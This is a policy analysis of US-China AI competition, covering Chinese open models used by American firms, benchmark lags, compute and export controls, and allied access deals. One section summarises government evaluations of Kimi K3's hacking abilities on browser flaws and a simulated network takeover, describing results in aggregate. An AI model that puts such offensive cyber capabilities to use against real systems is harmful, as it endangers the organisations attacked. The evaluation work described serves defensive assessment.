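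Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises around 250,000 support cases and calls a day. MeriTalk reports that Airbnb chose Qwen over American models for its cost and speed. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from Moonshot. This became public only when an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. DoorDash made significant use of 25 Chinese model families.

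Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely American companies use Chinese models. The chairmen report that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading website for open models. But many people download a model only to try it, and Anthropic noted in May that businesses still used open Chinese models less than closed American ones.

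The chairmen compare this to Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America before Congress paid $5 billion to replace it. The comparison is only partly convincing. DoorDash told investigators that one Chinese model, built into a larger system, might take six months to replace, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A downloaded model also keeps working if Beijing restricts the next version, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out. However, models can be harder to trace than network equipment, because companies can modify them, rename them and build them into other products.

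The security evidence varies in quality. The committees acknowledge that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk that user data goes to China. They also found that the Chinese military was buying systems based on some of the same models, which matters for judging the developers but does not make Airbnb's copy more dangerous. A more direct concern comes from independent researchers, who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company that programs with such a model could end up with security weaknesses it does not notice.

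Garbarino and Moolenaar recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published in the Party-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who call the investigation politically driven and warn that it will raise costs for American companies and consumers.

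Neither chairman proposed a general ban on commercial use, and the main bills before Congress would not impose one. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in October by a Democrat and a Republican, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. The Senate's draft defence budget has a similar rule for the Pentagon, but it also covers models "substantially derived" from Chinese ones through further training or distillation. That rule would probably cover Cursor's Composer 2. Suppliers that sell the same software to the government and private customers might then drop Chinese models altogether, as Zhou expects some to do.

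Such a rule would be hard to enforce, since a renamed model has no label showing its origin, and Anysphere's customers did not know what they were using. The rule would also not fix the relative weakness of American open-weight models, which led companies to use Chinese ones. In the most recent independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models.

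The chairmen therefore want a national effort to build American open-weight models, which Trump's AI Action Plan had already called for in 2025. Reflection AI, a start-up in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released one called Beam in early October 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI charge for access to closed models, so free alternatives threaten their sales. Nvidia gains from open models because the companies that download them need chips to run them.

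## How far behind Chinese models are, and how much chips explain

On most independent tests in 2026, the best Chinese models did about as well as the best American models from four to eight months earlier. The gap in compute is much wider. Rhodium Group expects the United States to have six or seven times as much compute in 2027 as all Chinese companies combined, unless Washington enforces its controls more strictly. Supporters of the controls say a shortage of chips keeps Chinese models behind, though critics point out that the models are not very far behind.

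### The lag in months

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In an analysis of models up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that every model to hold the highest score since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

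The table makes a similar comparison for newer models, using the index scores of 1 September 2026. It shows how long a Chinese model took to match some of the American records.

| American record | Score | First Chinese model to match it | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek's R1 | 4 |
| o1, December 2024 | 142.7 | Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking | 7 |
| o3, April 2025 | 147.1 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | 9 |
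| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | Zhipu's GLM-5.1 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.1 | Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max | 6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 156.2 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 5 |

The lag grew during 2025 and shrank again in 2026, but the scores are too uncertain for a change of a month or two to mean much. Kimi K3's 90% range covers about five points, which is more than four months of progress at the usual rate. By mid-August, no Chinese model had matched GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out in March. These scores do not include the considerably stronger models that American companies released in the autumn.

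A lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by eight points, or four months, since January. The lag was that short because American models had improved unusually fast that winter and spring, so the score Chinese developers had just reached was a fairly recent American one. At a slower pace of 14 points a year, the same eight-point gap would be a lag of seven months.

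### One model, five answers

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. Estimates of how far it trailed the best American models range from two months to eight:

| Basis of the estimate | Lag |
|---|---|
| Benchmark results that DeepSeek published | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own judgement in its technical paper | 3 to 6 months |
| British government tests of single hacking skills | 5 months |
| British government test of a long network attack | more than 7 months |
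| US government tests in five fields | about 8 months |

The longest estimate comes from CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It tested V4 Pro on hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and used a method from school testing to turn the results into one measure of ability. The chance that a model solves a task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

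Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has an even chance of solving the task. CAISI estimated all the abilities and difficulties together from which models had solved which tasks, and expressed ability on a scale like chess ratings. V4 Pro scored 800, close to GPT-5, which was eight months old. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of success, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

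The choice of tests explains most of the difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's. On three public mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, almost the same as GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A developer may train towards public tests or accidentally include their questions in the training data, and nobody outside CAISI can do either with PortBench. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw any results, while a developer can leave out tests on which its model did badly. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces the chip controls and may like to see a long lag. But DeepSeek also reported a lag. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's technical paper, which puts it at three to six months.

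Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gives 2.7%, from Stanford University's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. These figures can't be converted into months. On an easy test, strong and weak models score close to 100%, so a gap of 3% may hide a large difference in ability.

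### Kimi K3's hacking tests

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with benchmark results that suggested near parity with US models. On the 35 tests Moonshot chose, K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Artificial Analysis's independent index ranked K3 third in the world, behind those two models.

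A week later, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's CAISI published a less flattering result in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had tested K3's ability to attack computer systems. One test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into an attack. The model may only crash the program, or it may also read and change the program's memory. The last and most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

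K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models. But it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20.

The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines, which the model had to take over in 32 steps. A human expert would need around 20 hours. The average results were:

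| Model | Steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Best American models | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models succeeded in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it access. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms and was deliberately built with a path for the attack, so a real company's network would be harder to break into.

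The comparison favours the American models in one respect, because the testers switched off the safeguards that normally stop those models from helping with attacks, whereas K3's safeguards did not prevent it from trying. The way Moonshot hosted K3 allowed only a few tests, so the testers' estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than the estimates for other models.

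K3 trailed American models by about five months on Epoch AI's general index but looks further behind in hacking. One reason may be that American models had just made a large jump in hacking ability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published shortly before the K3 results, found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks, and about as well as one nearly seven months older on the simulated network. Open models had lagged by six to ten months through most of 2025. But the American models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the biggest improvements in hacking that UK AISI had measured. UK AISI warned that the shorter lag did not show whether open models would soon make a similar jump, and K3 had not made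 one by July.

UK AISI also thinks its tests slightly underrate open-weight models, because it did not adjust its setup to get the best out of them.

### The compute gap

Rhodium Group estimates that strict controls, rather than deals with Beijing, would double the US compute advantage over China in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1. By 2030 the advantage could range from 3:1, with deals and fast growth in Chinese chip production, to 17:1, with strict controls and slow growth. Anthropic cites a separate estimate of about 11:1 under stricter controls.

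These ratios compare national totals: all the compute installed in the United States against everything available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. No single company has all of the American compute, and much of it runs finished models for customers worldwide or does other work. If a Chinese company put most of its chips into one training run, its gap with American rivals could be smaller than the national gap.

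### Turning a compute gap into months

A simple model connects the two gaps. "Effective compute" means the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose that it grows g-fold every year in both countries, and that China always has k times less than the United States. China reaches today's American level after T years, when its growth has made up the factor k. That happens when g^T = k, so:

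T = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and better methods have let the same compute do two to six times as much each year. Multiplying these estimates gives a g between 10 and 30.

| Compute gap (k) | Rhodium Group's scenario | Lag if g = 10 | Lag if g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Deals, 2030, fast Chinese production | 6 months | 4 months |
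| 5 | Deals with slow production, or strict controls with fast production, 2030 | 8 months | 6 months |
| 7 | Deals, 2027 | 10 months | 7 months |
| 12 | Strict controls, 2027 | 13 months | 9 months |
| 17 | Strict controls, 2030, slow Chinese production | 15 months | 10 months |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It mainly shows that when progress is fast, even a large compute gap produces a short lag. Doubling the gap from 6 to 12 adds less than four months to the lag if g is 10, and about two and a half if g is 30. Anthropic believes that tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If g is 10, a 24-month lead from compute alone would require a gap of 100 to 1.

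The formula can also be badly wrong for individual models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with 5 × 10^26 operations and Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with 4.2 × 10^24, about 119 times fewer. The formula would put Moonshot one and a half to two years behind xAI. But Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, four months after Grok 4, and scored within a point of it on the index. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the formula to hold. xAI may have got less out of its compute than others did.

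Moonshot also had help that the formula leaves out. Researchers publish many of their methods, which talented people anywhere can improve on, and a company can shorten the lag further by distilling an American model. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own compute, people and data from what they get from the United States. The latter includes distillation, smuggled chips, training exercises bought from American suppliers, espionage, returning employees and the use of American models as research assistants. The measured lag combines the two, so it is a poor guide to how quickly China would advance if American companies slowed down or cut off this help.

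AI-assisted research could instead lengthen the lag. American companies increasingly use their models to develop the next ones, and a company with more compute can run more experiments. The leader's effective compute would then grow faster than its rival's, even if the ratio of chips stayed the same. In the extreme case, called full recursive self-improvement, models build their successors without human help. Rhodium Group thinks this is not yet possible but may be close. It says the fundamental question is whether self-improvement would give the leader a decisive advantage or work gradually. Anthropic expects the compute lead to matter a great deal during recursive self-improvement, while Jensen Huang sees it as a normal step in AI development.

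The compute ratio would matter even if there were no lag, because the country with 12 times the compute could run 12 times as many copies of an equally good model.

### What DeepSeek's costs show

DeepSeek's V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) are the best-known test of whether a developer needs many chips. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $6 million. Many commentators compared that with the billions American companies were spending and concluded that the chip controls had failed.

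The comparison was misleading because the $6 million covered a single training run, while the American billions also included earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a more suitable comparison in an essay that January, writing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, and V3 came roughly a year after the American models it resembled. He also judged V3 to be weaker than those models, which he counted as another factor of two in cost. Together, these two factors meant that a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as the American ones even if DeepSeek had done nothing unusual.

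Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took about 3.4 × 10^24 operations and training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 2.7 × 10^25, eight times as many, although the figure for Claude is speculative. Eight times V3's cost of $6 million is $48 million, which fits the description of Claude's cost as "a few tens of millions".

Amodei's claim that V3 was worse is the weak point in his argument. On Epoch AI's index, V3 scored 133.1, above the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) and just below the improved version of October 2024 (134.3). If V3 was about as good, the general trend explains a fourfold cut in cost, and DeepSeek achieved a further twofold cut itself. That is a real achievement, but far smaller than the popular claim that DeepSeek did for millions of dollars what had cost others billions.

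The opposing view is that the controls caused this efficiency. DeepSeek had to redesign its training to suit the slow links between its H800s. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models, adapting them efficiently and running them on small devices. Their data show that the shift followed the controls but not that the controls caused it, since any developer with a limited budget has a reason to save compute.

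Even if scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient, they might have done better with more chips. Amodei argued that companies spend the savings from better methods on training larger models, so efficiency makes each chip more valuable. He also argued that the most capable systems would need millions of chips, and that the controls mattered more after DeepSeek's success than before. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and he is the source for both the cost of Claude and the fourfold trend, though independent estimates broadly support them.

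DeepSeek's later results fit Amodei's argument better than the idea that chips no longer matter. R1 matched o1-mini, the first reasoning model to hold the American record, within about four months. The method behind reasoning models was new then, and companies could still get large improvements with little compute. DeepSeek later failed to train a successor on Huawei's chips, and in April 2026 its V4 Pro scored slightly below the eight-month-old GPT-5 on the index. By then, other Chinese companies had overtaken DeepSeek.

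V3 and R1 also tell us little about strict controls, because Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until late 2023.

### Have the controls slowed China?

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed if its companies had been free to buy chips since 2022, but several kinds of evidence suggest that the shortage has held them back. Chinese developers say so themselves. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who described the effect of getting restricted American chips as "huge, really huge". Such executives may exaggerate, since they also need to persuade Beijing to let them import chips, but they are well placed to judge the effect. According to Tao, Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told the Party-run Global Times that the gap "could persist for quite some time" and pointed to the cost of large training clusters.

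The main evidence against a large effect from export controls is that the lag has not grown. Washington tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, and in 2026 Chinese models still matched American records within five to nine months. But Chinese companies could buy H800s and then H20s, rent better chips in Malaysia, obtain smuggled ones and distil American models. The lag may have stayed steady because the controls had gaps, so it is weaker evidence of what controls without gaps would have done.

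Even without the controls, Chinese companies might have had less compute than American ones, because they spend less. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the year covered by Stanford's index, according to Caixin Global. If Chinese companies with free access to chips would have faced a compute gap of 3 to 1 instead of 6 to 1, then by the formula the controls would account for two and a half to four months of the lag. Nobody knows the right ratio, but the order of magnitude is plausible. It would mean that the controls have held Chinese models back by months and have had a considerably larger effect on how much AI China can run.

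The measured lag supports neither Anthropic's claim that export controls are "incredibly successful" nor the claim that they are useless. Most of the lag might exist without the controls. But a compute gap of 6 to 1 is more than large enough to explain a lag of four to eight months, which is surprisingly short for a gap that size.

Several forecasters expect the gap to grow. The Council on Foreign Relations suggested in the spring that American companies' use of AI in research might already be widening it. In late November, CNBC cited Tao as saying that restrictions on Nvidia chips and distillation could widen it through 2027. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Chinese developers took at least that long to match o3, which they did in January 2026.

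If the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to say why. American companies strengthened their defences against distillation in the autumn of 2026, the US government restricted remote access in November, and Nvidia stopped shipping H200s the same month. Each of these changes will probably slow Chinese developers, and all three will take effect at about the same time as AI takes over more of the research at American companies.

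### Adoption

A country can also gain from AI by using slightly older models more widely. Anthropic treats adoption at home and sales abroad as separate parts of the competition. It accepts that China could make up for weaker models by building them into its economy and security services faster, though it considers model capability more important. Wu (2026) argues in *Are the US’ AI models better than China’s?* that China is deliberately competing this way, with models that are cheap and good enough for mass use.

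More than 700 million people in China, about half the population, had used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to an official estimate that Tao cites. The estimate counts occasional users the same as people who use AI at work all day, so it doesn't measure how much AI contributes to the economy.

Price is China's clearest advantage, but its size depends on which American model is compared. At advertised prices, one attempt at UK AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. The Opus models are among the more expensive American ones, however, and Opus 4.6 got further than either Chinese model. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, V4 Pro cost less on five of seven tests, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

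Chinese models have spread unevenly abroad. Jin and colleagues found that American scientists mention Chinese open models in their papers about as often as Chinese scientists do, and that researchers at American companies also work with them. Yet American patents, which often name Llama, ChatGPT or Claude, hardly ever mention Qwen or DeepSeek. They suggest that lawyers and procurement rules discourage companies from naming Chinese models in formal documents, so patents probably understate how much companies use them.

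The shortage of chips also affects adoption, because every answer from a model takes compute. An American bank that downloads Qwen supplies its own chips, but a Chinese hospital has to rely on what China can make, import or rent. An industry analyst told the Global Times that after Nvidia stopped shipping the H200, Chinese companies had to revise plans to run their models on it. The analyst expected many of them to switch to domestic chips sooner.

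## How other countries are drawn in

The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. All 50 top-ranked general-purpose models come from these two countries, according to figures from the Center for a New American Security that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Some other countries have something both powers need. The Netherlands, for example, makes the best lithography machines, and Qatar and Malaysia have sites and electricity for data centres. Most governments have neither and depend on foreign companies' models.

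### The suppliers

Companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan dominate steps in chipmaking that the US export controls depend on. In 2023 SK Hynix and Samsung together sold 91% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, according to CSIS, so the US could not cut off China's supply without involving South Korean companies.

Governments of countries that make chipmaking equipment have limited ability to refuse US requests to restrict exports to China. Since December 2024, US export controls can apply to foreign-made equipment that contains even one American chip. A government that adopts matching controls can at least decide for itself which exports to license. Japan and the Netherlands have adopted such controls, and the United States has offered exemptions to Germany, South Korea and Singapore to encourage them to do the same.

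How much a country's companies lose when it joins US export controls depends on what they sell. China buys so much chipmaking equipment that a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker will struggle to replace the Chinese customers it loses. It may not win them back later, because they will have switched to Chinese tools. Samsung lost Huawei as a buyer of memory, but it can probably sell that memory to other customers because memory is scarce worldwide.

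CSIS saw two threats to this cooperation. Japan and Germany had fragile coalition governments, and South Korea's president had recently declared martial law, which made lasting commitments difficult. American tariffs or heavy-handed negotiating could also alienate the allies whose help Washington needed.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days in office, the Biden administration extended the chip controls to almost the whole world. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes how controls on China and a few other countries became a system governing who could import advanced chips, how many, and where they could install them. Jake Sullivan, quoted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), said the system was meant to keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries,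 and to spread American AI everywhere else.

| Tier | Countries | Access to AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 close allies, including the four suppliers | no cap and no individual licences |
| Middle | most of the world, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia | a cap for each country |
| Third | China, Russia and others under a US arms embargo | licence, with a presumption of denial |

Each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). BIS would presume approval up to that amount and refuse licences beyond it. For H100s, the cap works out as:

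790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

The cap limited total processing power, so it would have allowed only about 14,100 of Nvidia's much faster B300s. Chips below the US performance threshold, such as the H20, did not count toward it.

There were several ways around the cap:

- A single buyer could order the equivalent of up to 1,700 H100s without a licence, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*.
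- A government could double its country's cap by reaching an agreement with Washington.
- A company such as G42, in the United Arab Emirates, could apply to become a "national validated end user". It had to meet security standards and promise not to use the chips to violate human rights, for instance through mass surveillance (Carnegie Endowment (2025)). It could then buy the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years, according to the Biden White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
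- American and allied companies could obtain "universal" status and build data centres in most countries without further licences. They had to keep at least 75% of their restricted chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country.

None of these chips counted towards the host country's cap. An American cloud company with a million restricted chips could therefore have installed 70,000 H100s in Malaysia, more than the cap allowed the whole country to import.

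The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) argued that the rule would divide the world into a small group of dominant countries and everyone else, and would probably fail. Brookings also criticized the rule, in *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*. Some American allies resented being in the middle tier. The cap on chip imports was the same for every country in that tier, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* noted, so India could import no more than Switzerland, which has less than a hundredth of its population.

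The cap would hardly have affected a small country that wanted to run models for its own ministries and hospitals. At the H100's launch price, the 1,700 chips that needed no licence would have cost about $58 million, and all the chips allowed under the cap about $1.7 billion. The rule would mainly have affected countries that wanted to host very large data centres or train frontier models.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor, the GAO, explains that the rule nevertheless had not been repealed. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked whether Commerce should have sent its announcement to Congress for review, and the GAO concluded that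 it should have, because a blanket promise not to enforce a rule itself counts as a rule.

Commerce had promised a simpler replacement for the Diffusion Rule. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The remote access rule of November 2026 removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, and a licence exception that helps manufacturers move chips between countries during production.

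### Gulf deals and American packages

The Trump administration has negotiated access to chips with the Gulf states one at a time. The UAE secured a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that would power about 3.6 million H100s, more than 70 times the abandoned cap. In return, the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Saudi Arabia's state company HUMAIN has similarly aligned itself with American rules. It plans to spend more than $100 billion and build 2,200 megawatts of data centres.

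On 23 November 2026 Qatar got its own deal. Under the terms in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), Washington will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the administration now uses in place of "AI" under an executive order that the Bureau of Industry and Security cites.)

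The quantities are fairly close to what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed. If QAI bought only B300s, it would get the processing power of about 350,000 H100s, while a national validated end user could have bought the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips. The chips for American operators would not have counted towards Qatar's cap either, but those operators would have needed a combined total of about 2.9 million restricted chips worldwide to stay within the 7% limit.

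The bigger change is that a country's access can now depend on what it negotiates. Under the Diffusion Rule, any company outside the embargoed countries and Macau could apply on published terms. Qatar negotiated its terms after agreeing in May 2025 to an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, which includes investment in the United States. A government without that kind of money has less to bargain with.

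Host countries also get chips more easily if they let American companies run the data centres. The licence requirement that BIS introduced for Malaysia and four other countries that month exempts American-owned buyers. The exemption makes it easier for Washington to check who uses the chips, but puts Malaysian operators at a disadvantage in their own country.

The administration offers ready-made packages to countries that cannot negotiate like Qatar. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) announced the American AI Exports Program in July 2025. Under the program, groups of companies offer a "full stack" of hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications. It excludes Chinese companies and technology, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

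Companies submitted 78 applications (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). Commerce named the first 33 groups on 16 November 2026. American diplomats will offer foreign governments a "menu" of the groups' packages (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). The chosen groups get diplomatic support, faster licence reviews and referrals for federal financing, but they must still comply with export controls.

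Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway. For example, the software company Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 groups, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Cheap financing could persuade a poorer country to buy something it otherwise would not, but a referral for financing does not guarantee a loan. From 30 November companies could also apply for help with single deals without offering the full stack. That may suit customers better, though it departs from the original aim of exporting complete systems.

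The State Department has tried to bring allies together in Pax Silica, a US-led group concerned with AI supply chains. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reported on its expansion in June. In August the department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). Easier trade would benefit suppliers but would not by itself replace their Chinese orders.

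### China's offer

China mainly offers other countries free models. A government can run Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi K3 in its own data centre, which appeals most to countries that cannot afford American subscriptions for every school and ministry.

China has much less to offer in hardware. If Qatar filled its whole allowance with B300s, it would have the processing power of about 1.06 million H100s by the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's entire output for 2026 will be equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, and Chinese companies want more chips than Huawei can make. For now, a country that chooses Chinese models will usually run them on American chips. This also weakens the argument that the Diffusion Rule would have driven buyers to Chinese suppliers, at least for large data centres.

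Free models have political risks too. Beijing may withhold its best models, and in July 2026 there were reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models. A group representing 179 founders and companies wrote to the administration to defend continued access, and two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement supporting open models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, argued the other side in Washington that week. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that if the United States also began telling its allies which open models they may use, a country's fallback could depend on the same government as its first choice.

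### What allies learned in June 2026

Allied governments knew that Washington could cut off their access to American models, but the risk was theoretical until June 2026, when a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks. Customers who used the models through a big cloud provider lost access at the same time, because the order applied to Anthropic itself. Commerce had published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

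Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the early exemption for trusted partners that Washington can restore access selectively and may ask for concessions in return, such as limits on Chinese technology. The UAE accepted such conditions in its AI partnership with the United States, but there is little evidence yet that Washington will demand them for access to models alone. American AI companies also have a reason to resist further cut-offs because they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, although Anthropic had to comply in June regardless of its commercial interests.

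Woodward and Rogoyski compare allies' reliance on American AI to their reliance on GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. The risk of losing access helped persuade Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. The comparison helps explain why allies want an alternative to American AI, but it is less helpful on how they could get one, because a navigation satellite stays useful for years while a frontier model falls behind within months.

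### What "sovereign AI" can mean

Governments use the phrase "sovereign AI" for anything from complete self-sufficiency to a preference for local suppliers. Complete self-sufficiency is out of reach, since even the United States relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Training frontier models independently is also unrealistic for almost every other country. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, a normal size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. A country would also need experienced researchers, who are scarce and very expensive, and would have to keep buying new chips to stay competitive.

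Even the largest national programmes depend on imported chips. The UAE has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024 and has developed its own open-weight Falcon models, but it still relies on American chips. The European Union's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and start four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. Together they would have at most 500,000, fewer than the 550,000 at Colossus 2, a single data centre of SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. Europe would import the processors for its gigafactories. About 70% of the national projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

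A country with little compute can still gain some control at a much lower cost. These are Woodward and Rogoyski's rough estimates:

| Aim | What it takes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run models independently | a domestic data centre for government and critical services, using open-weight or licensed models | tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Control data | laws on who may use national data, and the power to audit AI systems | modest, mostly legal work |
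| Serve local needs | open-weight models adapted to national languages and priorities | under $10 million per model |
| Judge and operate AI | independent testing and trained staff | tens of millions of dollars a year |

India's government supports Sarvam, a family of models trained on Indian languages, and uses them in health and education. Kenya instead uses its geothermal power to attract foreign partners who build data centres there. This brings in computing capacity but leaves the country dependent on foreign hardware and platforms.

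The compute needed to match an older model also halves about every eight months as training methods improve, so after two years it is about an eighth of the original amount. The resulting model can sort security alerts, review code and do much of a government's routine work. It gives less protection against attackers who use the newest models, so Woodward and Rogoyski think access to those models will remain a security concern even for countries that follow their advice.

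They also advise governments to store their own copies of open-weight models and keep enough hardware to run them, in case downloads stop.

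## The argument that democracies should lead in AI

Washington's chip controls cost Dutch and South Korean companies some of their Chinese customers, and its power over American models worries the governments that depend on them. Supporters of American policy defend these costs mainly with an argument about who ought to have the best AI. It has three premises:

1. Advanced AI will soon give whoever leads in it a large military and economic advantage.
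2. Authoritarian governments would use that advantage worse than democracies would, partly because AI would free rulers from needing people to enforce their orders.
3. Democracies can gain and keep a lead, chiefly by having more compute.

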